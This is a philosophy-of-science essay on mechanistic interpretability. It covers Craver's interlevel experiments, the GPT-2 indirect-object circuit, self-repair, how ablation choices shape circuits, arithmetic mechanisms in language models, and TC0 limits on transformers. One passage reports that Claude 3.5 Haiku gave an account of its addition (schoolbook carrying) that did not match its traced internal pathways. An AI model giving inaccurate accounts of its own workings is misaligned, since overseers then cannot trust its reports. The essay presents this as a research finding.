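Baumgartner and Casini argue that no intervention on a whole can meet this standard. Someone's reading can't change unless some of the parts involved in it change too, so whatever changes the reading also changes some of those parts, like the drug with two effects. It doesn't change them by way of the reading, because on Craver's own view a whole doesn't cause what its parts do.

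Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, raises a similar worry. If the only way to change a whole is to change its parts, then every part that passes the experiment from below automatically passes the one from above. She finds a better reading in Craver's work, where intervening on a whole means setting its inputs. The experimenter shows the reader a word and records what the patch of cortex does. Neuroscientists do run such experiments, and parts can fail them, since many parts of the brain won't respond. But this kind of experiment shows only that the word caused the activity, which is ordinary causation.

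Franklin-Hall's main objection applies even on the better reading. She considers how a neuron releases neurotransmitters at one end when it receives them at the other. In the textbook explanation, receptors open, sodium rushes in, a wave of electrical change travels along the cell, and calcium triggers the release. She compares this with a model that cuts the neuron into four large chunks, each changing the state of the next. The chunks and the causal relations between them are real, but nobody would accept the model as an explanation of how a neuron works.

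Quarter-neurons pass Craver's test. Changing the input to one of them, or how it responds to that input, can change whether the neuron releases neurotransmitters. When the neuron receives neurotransmitters, the output of every quarter changes. Franklin-Hall also tries requiring that a part's properties be as stable as the behaviour it explains, but this doesn't rule out quarter-neurons, because they pass signals along for as long as the neuron does. She isn't satisfied with using the parts that scientists use either, since that doesn't explain why those parts are good ones.

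She is right that the test gives no reason to prefer channels to quarter-neurons, but quarter-neurons do contribute to the release, so it isn't a mistake that they pass. Researchers can apply the test only after someone has chosen how to divide the system. This is also true of neural networks. If researchers cut a twelve-layer transformer into four blocks of three layers, every block would very probably pass. Researchers who list the attention heads behind some behaviour are therefore assuming that heads are suitable parts, which the test can't establish.

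### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver revised the test with two colleagues. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, treat a phenomenon as a process that runs from an input condition to an output condition. A part is constitutively relevant if its activity lies causally between the two, an idea that Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had developed earlier. To establish relevance, it is enough to obtain three results and meet a fourth condition:

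1. When experimenters set up the input and inhibit the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
2. When they stimulate the part's activity, the output occurs.
3. When they set up the input and the output occurs, the part's activity occurs too.
4. The activity in the third experiment is of the same kind as the activity in the first two, and the ranges of its strength overlap.

The fourth condition gives the method its name, matched interlevel experiments. Under this condition, researchers can't use an electric shock to draw conclusions about reading if the shock is far stronger than anything the cells produce when someone reads.

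The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood. Both are relevant, but removing one has no effect because the other compensates. They also mention the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal shaft. A bicycle needs it, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

Baumgartner and Casini object that the new method therefore can't exclude anything, because a part that fails one of the experiments might be irrelevant or might be like a kidney. They also argue that the method no longer tests for a special relation between a whole and its parts. Tapping a worm on the head changes the input to its movement, and recording from its neurons shows what the tap causes. Changing the phenomenon itself, which is the way outputs depend on inputs, would require something like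 rewiring the worm's brain, and the method doesn't involve that.

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, develops the second point, arguing that the revision reduces constitution to causal mediation, in which one event causes another by way of a third. She uses classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell, to argue that experiments meeting the new conditions establish mediation and never require the further idea of constitution. She doesn't think this undermines mechanistic explanation, which she thinks gets its power from careful methods for studying complicated causal structures.

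Baumgartner and his co-authors prefer to keep constitution as a separate relation. On their account, as Şerban and Holm describe it in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, constitution is the best explanation of why nobody can change a phenomenon without also changing its components. This preserves the distinction, but it means that researchers infer constitution from repeated failures to change the phenomenon alone.

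Şerban's conclusion changes little for anyone trying to find out which parts of a system matter, because the experiments are the same whatever one calls the relation they reveal. The inability to exclude parts is a more practical problem, and it is serious in neural networks, where compensation like that found in kidneys is common.

### The same experiments on a network

In the experiment from above, a researcher gives a network an input that produces the behaviour, then records the activations or trains a probe to decode information from them. In the experiment from below, the researcher ablates or patches a component. Patching often comes closer to meeting the matching condition because it pastes in a value that the component produces on some other input, whereas setting a component to zero may give it a value it never takes. Patching still doesn't meet the condition perfectly. Rushing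 and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablation can put the whole network into a combination of states that no input would produce.

Decoding information from part of a system is only weak evidence that the system uses it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out from the ripples which word they spelled. The ripples carry information about the word, but the pond doesn't use it for anything. One of Hu and colleagues' principles for inferring mechanisms is to distinguish information that is present from information that is used. They cite a study in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

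Millière and Buckner describe a more direct way to test whether a model uses the information it encodes. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the language model BERT keeps track of relative clauses, such as "that the boys like" in "The book that the boys like is new", when it matches a verb to its subject. They trained probes to detect whether a word was inside such a clause, which gave them directions in the model's activations. Then they shifted the representation at the verb's position along those directions, so that it wrongly indicated "inside" or "outside", and left the rest unchanged. If one shift makes the model choose more wrong verb forms and the opposite shift makes it choose fewer, as linguistic theory predicts, the model is using information about relative clauses.

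### The circuit for indirect objects

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to find all the parts behind one behaviour of a language model. It studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object.

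Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences. (With different prompts and scoring, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found an accuracy of 79.7%.)

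They searched backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes, rather than everywhere as in ordinary patching. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the final scores with the contribution it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names, so that no name stands out as the answer. For three heads, this sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to Mary and copy the name to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them Name Movers. In a separate check, Name Movers that attended fully to a name put it among the model's top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called Negative Name Movers, lowered the score of the name they attended to.

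The next step was to find out why Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John. Patching the routes into the Name Movers identified four heads that turn the Name Movers' attention away from John, the subject of the second clause. Patching the routes into those four heads revealed others that detect that John has already appeared. Together the heads find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

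The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages, the circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. But they kept the MLPs intact, and the model couldn't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit is not the whole mechanism.

The Name Movers were the heads with the strongest direct influence on the answer. To check that they hadn't missed any, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once and expected the circuit to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads now copied the name, much as one kidney compensates when the other is removed. Wang and colleagues called the eight of these other heads with the largest effect Backup Name Movers.

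Had they relied on ablation alone, they might have dismissed the Name Movers in the way Craver dismissed blood flow. One remedy is to remove parts in groups. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. A description that includes one circuit will perform as well as the model, but if researchers remove that circuit from both, the description fails while the model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore require a circuit $C$ to resemble the full model $M$ under damage as well. For every set of components $K$ in the circuit,

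$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference and $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". For random sets and for whole classes of heads, it was small. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original 3.56. The circuit therefore describes the undamaged model fairly well but doesn't always predict what the model will do without some of its heads.

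### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backups to form. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain player plays, and ablated its layers one at a time. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

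Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing else changed when researchers removed the head, the score would fall by exactly that amount, so they define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

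Some of this isn't repair in any ordinary sense. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number $S$ that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

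Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head adds 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. This drop is less than half the expected 0.5, even though no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Removing a component can also look like it triggers repair because it removes the opposition to that component. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, and the score falls by only 0.3. Similarly, in the indirect-object circuit, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the Name Movers are removed to the two Negative Name Movers, which no longer have a strongly predicted name to suppress. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to the names once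 the Name Movers are removed, and copy them.

Layers also oppose one another in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was around −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. In such models, ablating a layer may have a small effect partly because the next layer has less to undo. This pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2,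 because GPT-2 doesn't show it.

A large ablation effect is therefore better evidence for identifying parts than a small one. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair rarely ruins the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even when self-repair hides much of their effect. But researchers may include or leave out borderline components depending on how well the network happens to compensate for their removal.

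It is less clear whether the backup heads belong to the mechanism. McGrath and colleagues ask a version of this question, which is whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the ones that would take over if that component were removed. If the phenomenon is how the intact GPT-2 completes a sentence, the Name Movers are mainly responsible. If it is the model's capacity to complete the sentence even after damage, the backup heads are also relevant.

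Backup heads and Name Movers are also less distinct than the name "backup" suggests. Four of the eight backup heads behaved much like Name Movers even before Wang and colleagues removed anything. Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads moving names in ordinary text, and when they gave these heads the input that Name Movers normally receive, the heads began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the Name Movers respond first in these sentences.

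Hu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in mice, where a region of motor cortex keeps a planned movement ready during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Both experiments were needed to show that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Hu and colleagues use the case to distinguish the roles of individual parts from how those roles depend on one another.

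### Knowing that a part matters and knowing what it does

Even a part that passes every test may do something quite different from what its effects suggest. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so its design can be used to check the results. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

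Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, from which a neuroscientist might conclude that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game may need and another may not. Recordings were also misleading, since the activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen even though the chip's design gives them no direct connection with brightness.

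The lesions in Jonas and Kording's study correctly identified transistors that the chip needs to start *Donkey Kong*, although critics often cite the study as evidence against lesion experiments. By Craver's standard, those transistors may well belong to the mechanism, but this doesn't show that their function has anything to do with *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the researchers could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, instead of starting a whole game.

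Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They also describe a case in which different lesions lead to contradictory conclusions even about relevance. Suddenly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird soon sings normally again. The sudden loss disturbs other circuits connected to the region, which makes the region look more important for singing than it is. In transformers, self-repair tends to have the opposite effect, making a component look less important than it is.

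To establish a role, they recommend stating exactly what operation a part performs and working out what should change, and what should stay the same, if the statement is true. Part of the work on the indirect-object circuit meets this standard. Wang and colleagues thought that the heads that detect a repeated name pass on the position of its first occurrence, not the name itself. Ablating the heads could not have shown which of the two they pass on. To test their account, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences where the position was different, and the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the heads that receive this information. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much.

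Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model finds its answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing about the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in them.

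## How the description of a behaviour shapes the mechanism that is found

Wang and colleagues wanted to find the circuit GPT-2 small uses to name Mary as the person John gives a drink to, but first they had to turn that loose description into something measurable. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a set of prompts, a rule for which answer counts as correct, and a measure of success. Researchers also have to choose a contrast, which is the activity they substitute for a component's normal activity, and a threshold for how large an effect must be before they include a component in the circuit. For a network, delineating the behaviour consists mostly of making these choices. Changing one of them can change which parts seem to belong to the mechanism, even though the choices look like technical details.

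### Contrasts, measures and thresholds

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a network's weights, so they knew the correct explanation in advance. One network reports, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. To do this, its attention head needs positional information, which is the same for every input. If researchers ablate the relevant connection by replacing its signal with the value from another input, the positional information survives and the connection looks unnecessary. If they replace the signal with zeros, the information disappears and the connection looks essential. Both results are correct, and Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until researchers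 have also chosen the type of ablation and the measure.

The same goes for the indirect-object task. Setting a component's output to zero can remove whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name, whereas replacing that output with its average over similar sentences preserves that tendency. Researchers who use averages are asking how the model selects a name, given that it will output one.

Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, and only at the word positions Wang and colleagues specified, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right name was larger than the full model's. Scores fell when they ablated at every word position, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. The score above 100%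 is the most worrying, because that version of the test is closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed.

Even the way of averaging matters. Let $d_M(x)$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $x$, and $d_C(x)$ the circuit's. Researchers can compute the score in either of two ways:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)}\right].$$

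Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average difference by the model's, which can hide large mismatches that offset each other. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 100%, while averaging the two ratios (75% and 300%) gives 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model well on average but badly on many individual prompts.

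*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors for the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a sharp peak at the MLPs around layer 16, while swapping words produced a peak two to five times lower. This matters for Meng and colleagues' work tracing facts to middle-layer MLPs, because they used noise.

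On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, they detected one of the three Name Movers and one of the two Negative Name Movers by swapping names, but none of the three Name Movers by adding noise. With the logit difference, swapping names let them detect both Negative Name Movers. When they used noise, one first-layer head appeared to harm performance, although other evidence suggests it helps. Its usual attention pattern had largely vanished, so the noise had probably stopped it from working normally.

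The mechanism found also depends on the direction of patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring a component's normal activity in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it in a normal run tests whether it is necessary. If two heads can each supply the name, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

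Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of how a threshold affects the mechanism found. They studied a small transformer that predicts the next function argument in a piece of documentation. An automatic method deleted each connection whose removal changed the output by less than a set threshold. It kept 129 connections at a threshold of 0.005 and 52 at a threshold of 0.02.

### Other prompts for the same behaviour

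Wang and colleagues' circuit supposedly works by discarding any name that occurs twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of prompts where this procedure should fail, using 200 of each. One kind repeated both names by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives something away. The other kind mentioned Mary three times.

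| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model got worse as Mary was mentioned more often, but the circuit on its own kept giving the right answer. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to how they had isolated the circuit. They had averaged out every route into the heads that detect repetition, except the one from John's second mention. Those heads could therefore signal only that John's name was repeated. Since the circuit needed only that signal to choose Mary, the ablation had in effect supplied the answer.

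Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with ten extra connections for each additional mention of Mary, and these circuits reproduced about 77% of the model's logit difference. The same heads were therefore involved in a wider set of prompts, but the description of them as discarding whatever is repeated no longer fit. The researchers could only partly explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. An early head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the correct answer.

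In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, recording the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, depending on which of the two names in the prompt came first. Wording, which they varied in fifteen ways, made little difference there but mattered more in Pythia-160M, another small model.

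One of GPT-2's Name Movers appears in both groups but receives very different input in each. If the right name comes second in the opening clause, earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the Name Mover responds to that mark. If the right name comes first, this can't work, and the model relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. "Completing the sentence with the indirect object" therefore covers two ways of finding a name that share most of their heads. Averaging over both orders gives a circuit that describes neither way very precisely.

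### Explaining only the right answers

Zhang and colleagues point out that circuits usually reproduce a model's successes well but its mistakes poorly. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so its errors barely affect an average. Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but made the same mistake on 15.2% of those it got wrong. Three circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

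Errors tend to be close calls, which a slight change can reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with equally close correct answers on the indirect-object task. The gap between errors and correct answers remained. They then restored some of the omitted heads at particular word positions, making 63 additions in all, and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random sets of 63 additions never reproduced more than 41.3% of the errors.

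Some of the missing influence came from the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues made the added heads carry information from "snack" instead of the original object, the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The choice between Mary and John unexpectedly depended partly on whether John was giving away a bone or a snack.

It is better to treat the phenomenon as choosing a name, rather than as choosing the correct name, and to require an explanation to produce the model's errors too. GPT-2 runs the same weights whether it is about to be right or wrong, and only the researchers' answer key separates the two kinds of prompt. A physiologist can explain a healthy heartbeat without explaining every irregular one, but an irregular heartbeat often has a physical cause that is absent in a healthy heart. Zhang and colleagues treat matching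 the errors as a necessary but not sufficient test, since a circuit could match them through a different mechanism.

### How a language model adds

In the examples so far, changing the description of a behaviour changed the mechanism that researchers found. Research on arithmetic also provides examples of the reverse, where the mechanism found changed the description. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a replacement for the model's MLPs out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced which features influenced which, and checked these connections by intervening on the original model.

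They found two pathways running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, using what amounts to a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. This works whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum, and it needs no separate step for carrying.

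When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. That is plausible, though the researchers traced the features behind the answer "95" and not those behind the explanation.

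The model still takes two numbers and returns their sum, and the two pathways explain how. But the finding shows that adding is different from describing how one adds. Anyone who had taken the model's account as a description of its calculation would have tried to explain a carrying step that the traced pathways don't contain.

Another result did change the description of the phenomenon. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in astronomical tables, columns of costs and academic citations. In one citation, the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The mechanism is therefore used for more than answering sums, and a researcher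 testing arithmetic would be unlikely to think of including citations.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. To reason about things that repeat in cycles, such as months, the model uses ordinary base-10 addition instead of counting round a circle of twelve. The study identifies 28 neurons in one layer that help to compute the sum. But the researchers had to intervene very strongly on the sum's representation to steer the answers, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute too.

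Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. Their results show that these pathways exist in one model, but not how often the model relies on them.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that four language models use to solve short arithmetic problems. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number was a single token, and kept only the prompts the models answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, the circuit they found accounted for 96% of performance by their measure. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later MLPs were enough to produce the right answers.

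Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons raise the scores of other groups of numbers, and 158 gets the highest score because enough neurons raise its score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule covered.

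About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers eventually analysed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as separate circuits. "Doing arithmetic" was a reasonable description of the behaviour, but it didn't correspond to a single mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) divides the task further by intervening on the neurons for the units digit and checking whether a carry then reaches the tens. The results suggest that the circuits for different digits work largely independently and that something else handles the carry.

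*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a field divided between people who find algorithms in these models and those who find heuristics. The disagreement is partly about words. Combining an estimate with an exact last digit can be called an algorithm, since it gives the right answer whenever the estimate is close enough, but its steps could easily be carried out by neurons that each follow a narrow heuristic. The disagreement is also partly about which models and prompts researchers study. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small transformer trained on multiplication, with spaces between the digits, does represent the carry explicitly. According to the paper, this doesn't conflict with the work on heuristics, because the training data of large language models never forced them to learn a systematic carry.

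A single model can also use several methods at once. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by identifying Texas and partly by going straight from Dallas to Austin. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) therefore recommend asking which kinds of mechanism carry out a given task, rather than where language models in general belong on a scale from memorisation to understanding.

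### Written labels, and what behaviour can contribute

CLIP, the network that classified an apple as a phone because of a paper label, is another case where the description of the behaviour is redrawn. CLIP was trained to pair images with text, and a picture containing the word "phone" is a fairly good match for the text "phone". The classification is a mistake only if CLIP is described as recognising objects. Its neurons that respond to both images and text support a different description, in which CLIP matches pictures to words for whatever the pictures show or spell out. Kästner and Crook stress that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted the problem, and they worry about a system with a similar weakness scanning for weapons at an airport. Still, knowing about the neurons mainly helps people decide what to test, because once someone has thought of sticking labels on fruit,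 they can confirm the new description without looking inside the network.

Williams and colleagues think researchers in mechanistic interpretability have been too quick to contrast their work with the study of behaviour. They argue that behaviour gives researchers the phenomena to explain and then continues to constrain the explanation. This is their reply to the usual argument for the contrast, which is that outputs can't reveal which algorithm a model uses. They want experiments on edge cases and on how performance breaks down, rather than benchmark scores, because different algorithms produce different behaviour under those conditions.

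A model's arithmetic errors can indicate how it adds. A model that only estimated sums would mostly miss by small amounts, whereas one that worked out each digit separately would sometimes get a single digit wrong, giving 495 when the answer is 595. *Addition in Four Movements* cites work by Levy and Geva, who found separate groups of neurons for each decimal place and used them to explain why models typically make single-digit mistakes. Sternberg's experiment on searching a list similarly used response times to infer a mechanism, but it didn't rule out some of the alternatives. So Williams and colleagues are right that studies of behaviour and studies of mechanism aren't rivals, though behaviour alone may not settle which mechanism is at work.

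In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues give advice for the related debate about whether deep networks explain how the brain sees. They recommend that researchers define what they mean by explanation, specify what they are trying to explain, say which features of the model do the explaining, accept that any model is partial, and be clear about what has to be intelligible and to whom. The advice to specify what is being explained bears most directly on circuits. Recognising objects, seeing colour and judging how similar two things look are different phenomena, and a network might help explain one without addressing the others. Two scientists can therefore disagree about whether a network explains vision when each is right about their own question. Colaço and colleagues add that scientists often revise their idea of a phenomenon as they learn more, so they may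 need to specify it again as the research proceeds.

A claim such as "these 26 heads are how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects" is much too loose by this standard. A better version would specify the sentence patterns, state that the contrast presupposes that the model expects a name, and say whether the circuit is meant to account for errors.

### Whether a mechanism that depends on the question is less real

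The Tracr network gives good reason not to conclude in general that an ablation created a circuit just because the circuit changes with the ablation. Its two circuits differ because the researchers asked two questions, one that includes working out positions and one that takes positions for granted. Anyone who has read the program can predict which connection will drop out, and why. The anti-realist in Werberich's paper similarly suspects that mechanisms depend on the perspective of whoever describes them, but here the choice of ablation makes the question more precise without making the mechanism any less real.

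Other kinds of dependence are harder to justify. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit's score kept rising as they used more sentences to compute the averages for the ablation. That number has no bearing on how GPT-2 chooses a name, so the score reflects the procedure. So do the results for the head that seemed harmful under random noise and the circuit that outperformed the model because the ablation had supplied the answer.

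Researchers have no program to consult for a trained network, but they can test whether differences between circuits follow from differences between questions. They could take a circuit found by replacing activations with their averages, predict which components would be added if the activations were replaced with zeros, and then run that test. They could also check whether a circuit found on one set of prompts predicts the effects of new interventions on another set. If circuits kept changing unpredictably, and each worked only under the procedure that produced it, the anti-realist would have a strong case.

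On the indirect-object task, the evidence supports realism about the heads more strongly than realism about the algorithm. Every head that Zhang and Nanda detected was already in Wang and colleagues' circuit, whichever corruption and measure they used, and all 26 heads reappeared when Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts. The evidence is weaker for the three-step procedure that the heads supposedly carry out, which fails when both names are repeated and omits the effects of word order and of the object.

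## What a network's architecture rules out

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object in three steps, which have to happen in order. A transformer can carry out steps that depend on one another only in successive components, because all the attention heads in a layer work at the same time on what earlier layers have left in the residual stream. A signal in GPT-2 small passes through at most 24 components, two in each layer, so three steps fit easily. An account that needed 40 components to act one after another would fail the bottom-up constraint, and researchers could reject it without running an experiment.

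The programmed architecture alone rules this out. This resembles the rejection of serial models of cognition that Werberich describes, except that anyone can count the steps in a transformer.

Counting steps excludes less than it seems to, however. Suppose a network has to say whether the number of lit lamps in a row is odd. The obvious procedure goes along the row and flips a switch at every lit lamp. For a row of 1,000 lamps, GPT-2 small can't do this in a single pass. But let $S$ be the number of lit lamps, and let $[S \geq k]$ be 1 if at least $k$ are lit and 0 otherwise. Then

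$$\sum_{k\ \text{odd}} [S \geq k] \;-\; \sum_{k\ \text{even}} [S \geq k] \;=\; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is odd}\\ 0 & \text{if } S \text{ is even.}\end{cases}$$

With three lit lamps, the count reaches two odd thresholds (1 and 3) and one even threshold (2), and subtracting the number of even thresholds from the number of odd ones gives $2 - 1 = 1$. With four lit lamps, the result is $2 - 2 = 0$. A network can test all the thresholds at once, so two stages are enough however long the row is. So although a shallow network can't flip the switch 1,000 times, it may still be able to tell whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even.

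### The class TC0

A threshold gate tests whether a count reaches a threshold. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve under two limits. As the input gets longer, the circuit's depth (the longest path from input to output) must stay constant, and the number of gates must grow no faster than some power of the input's length. The lamp problem is in TC0, and so are sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers.

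In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that, for an input of $n$ tokens, the network stores each value in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, and that its components need little memory to compute. The assumption about bits is realistic, since $\log_2 n$ is about 20 for a million tokens and real networks typically use 16 or 32 bits.

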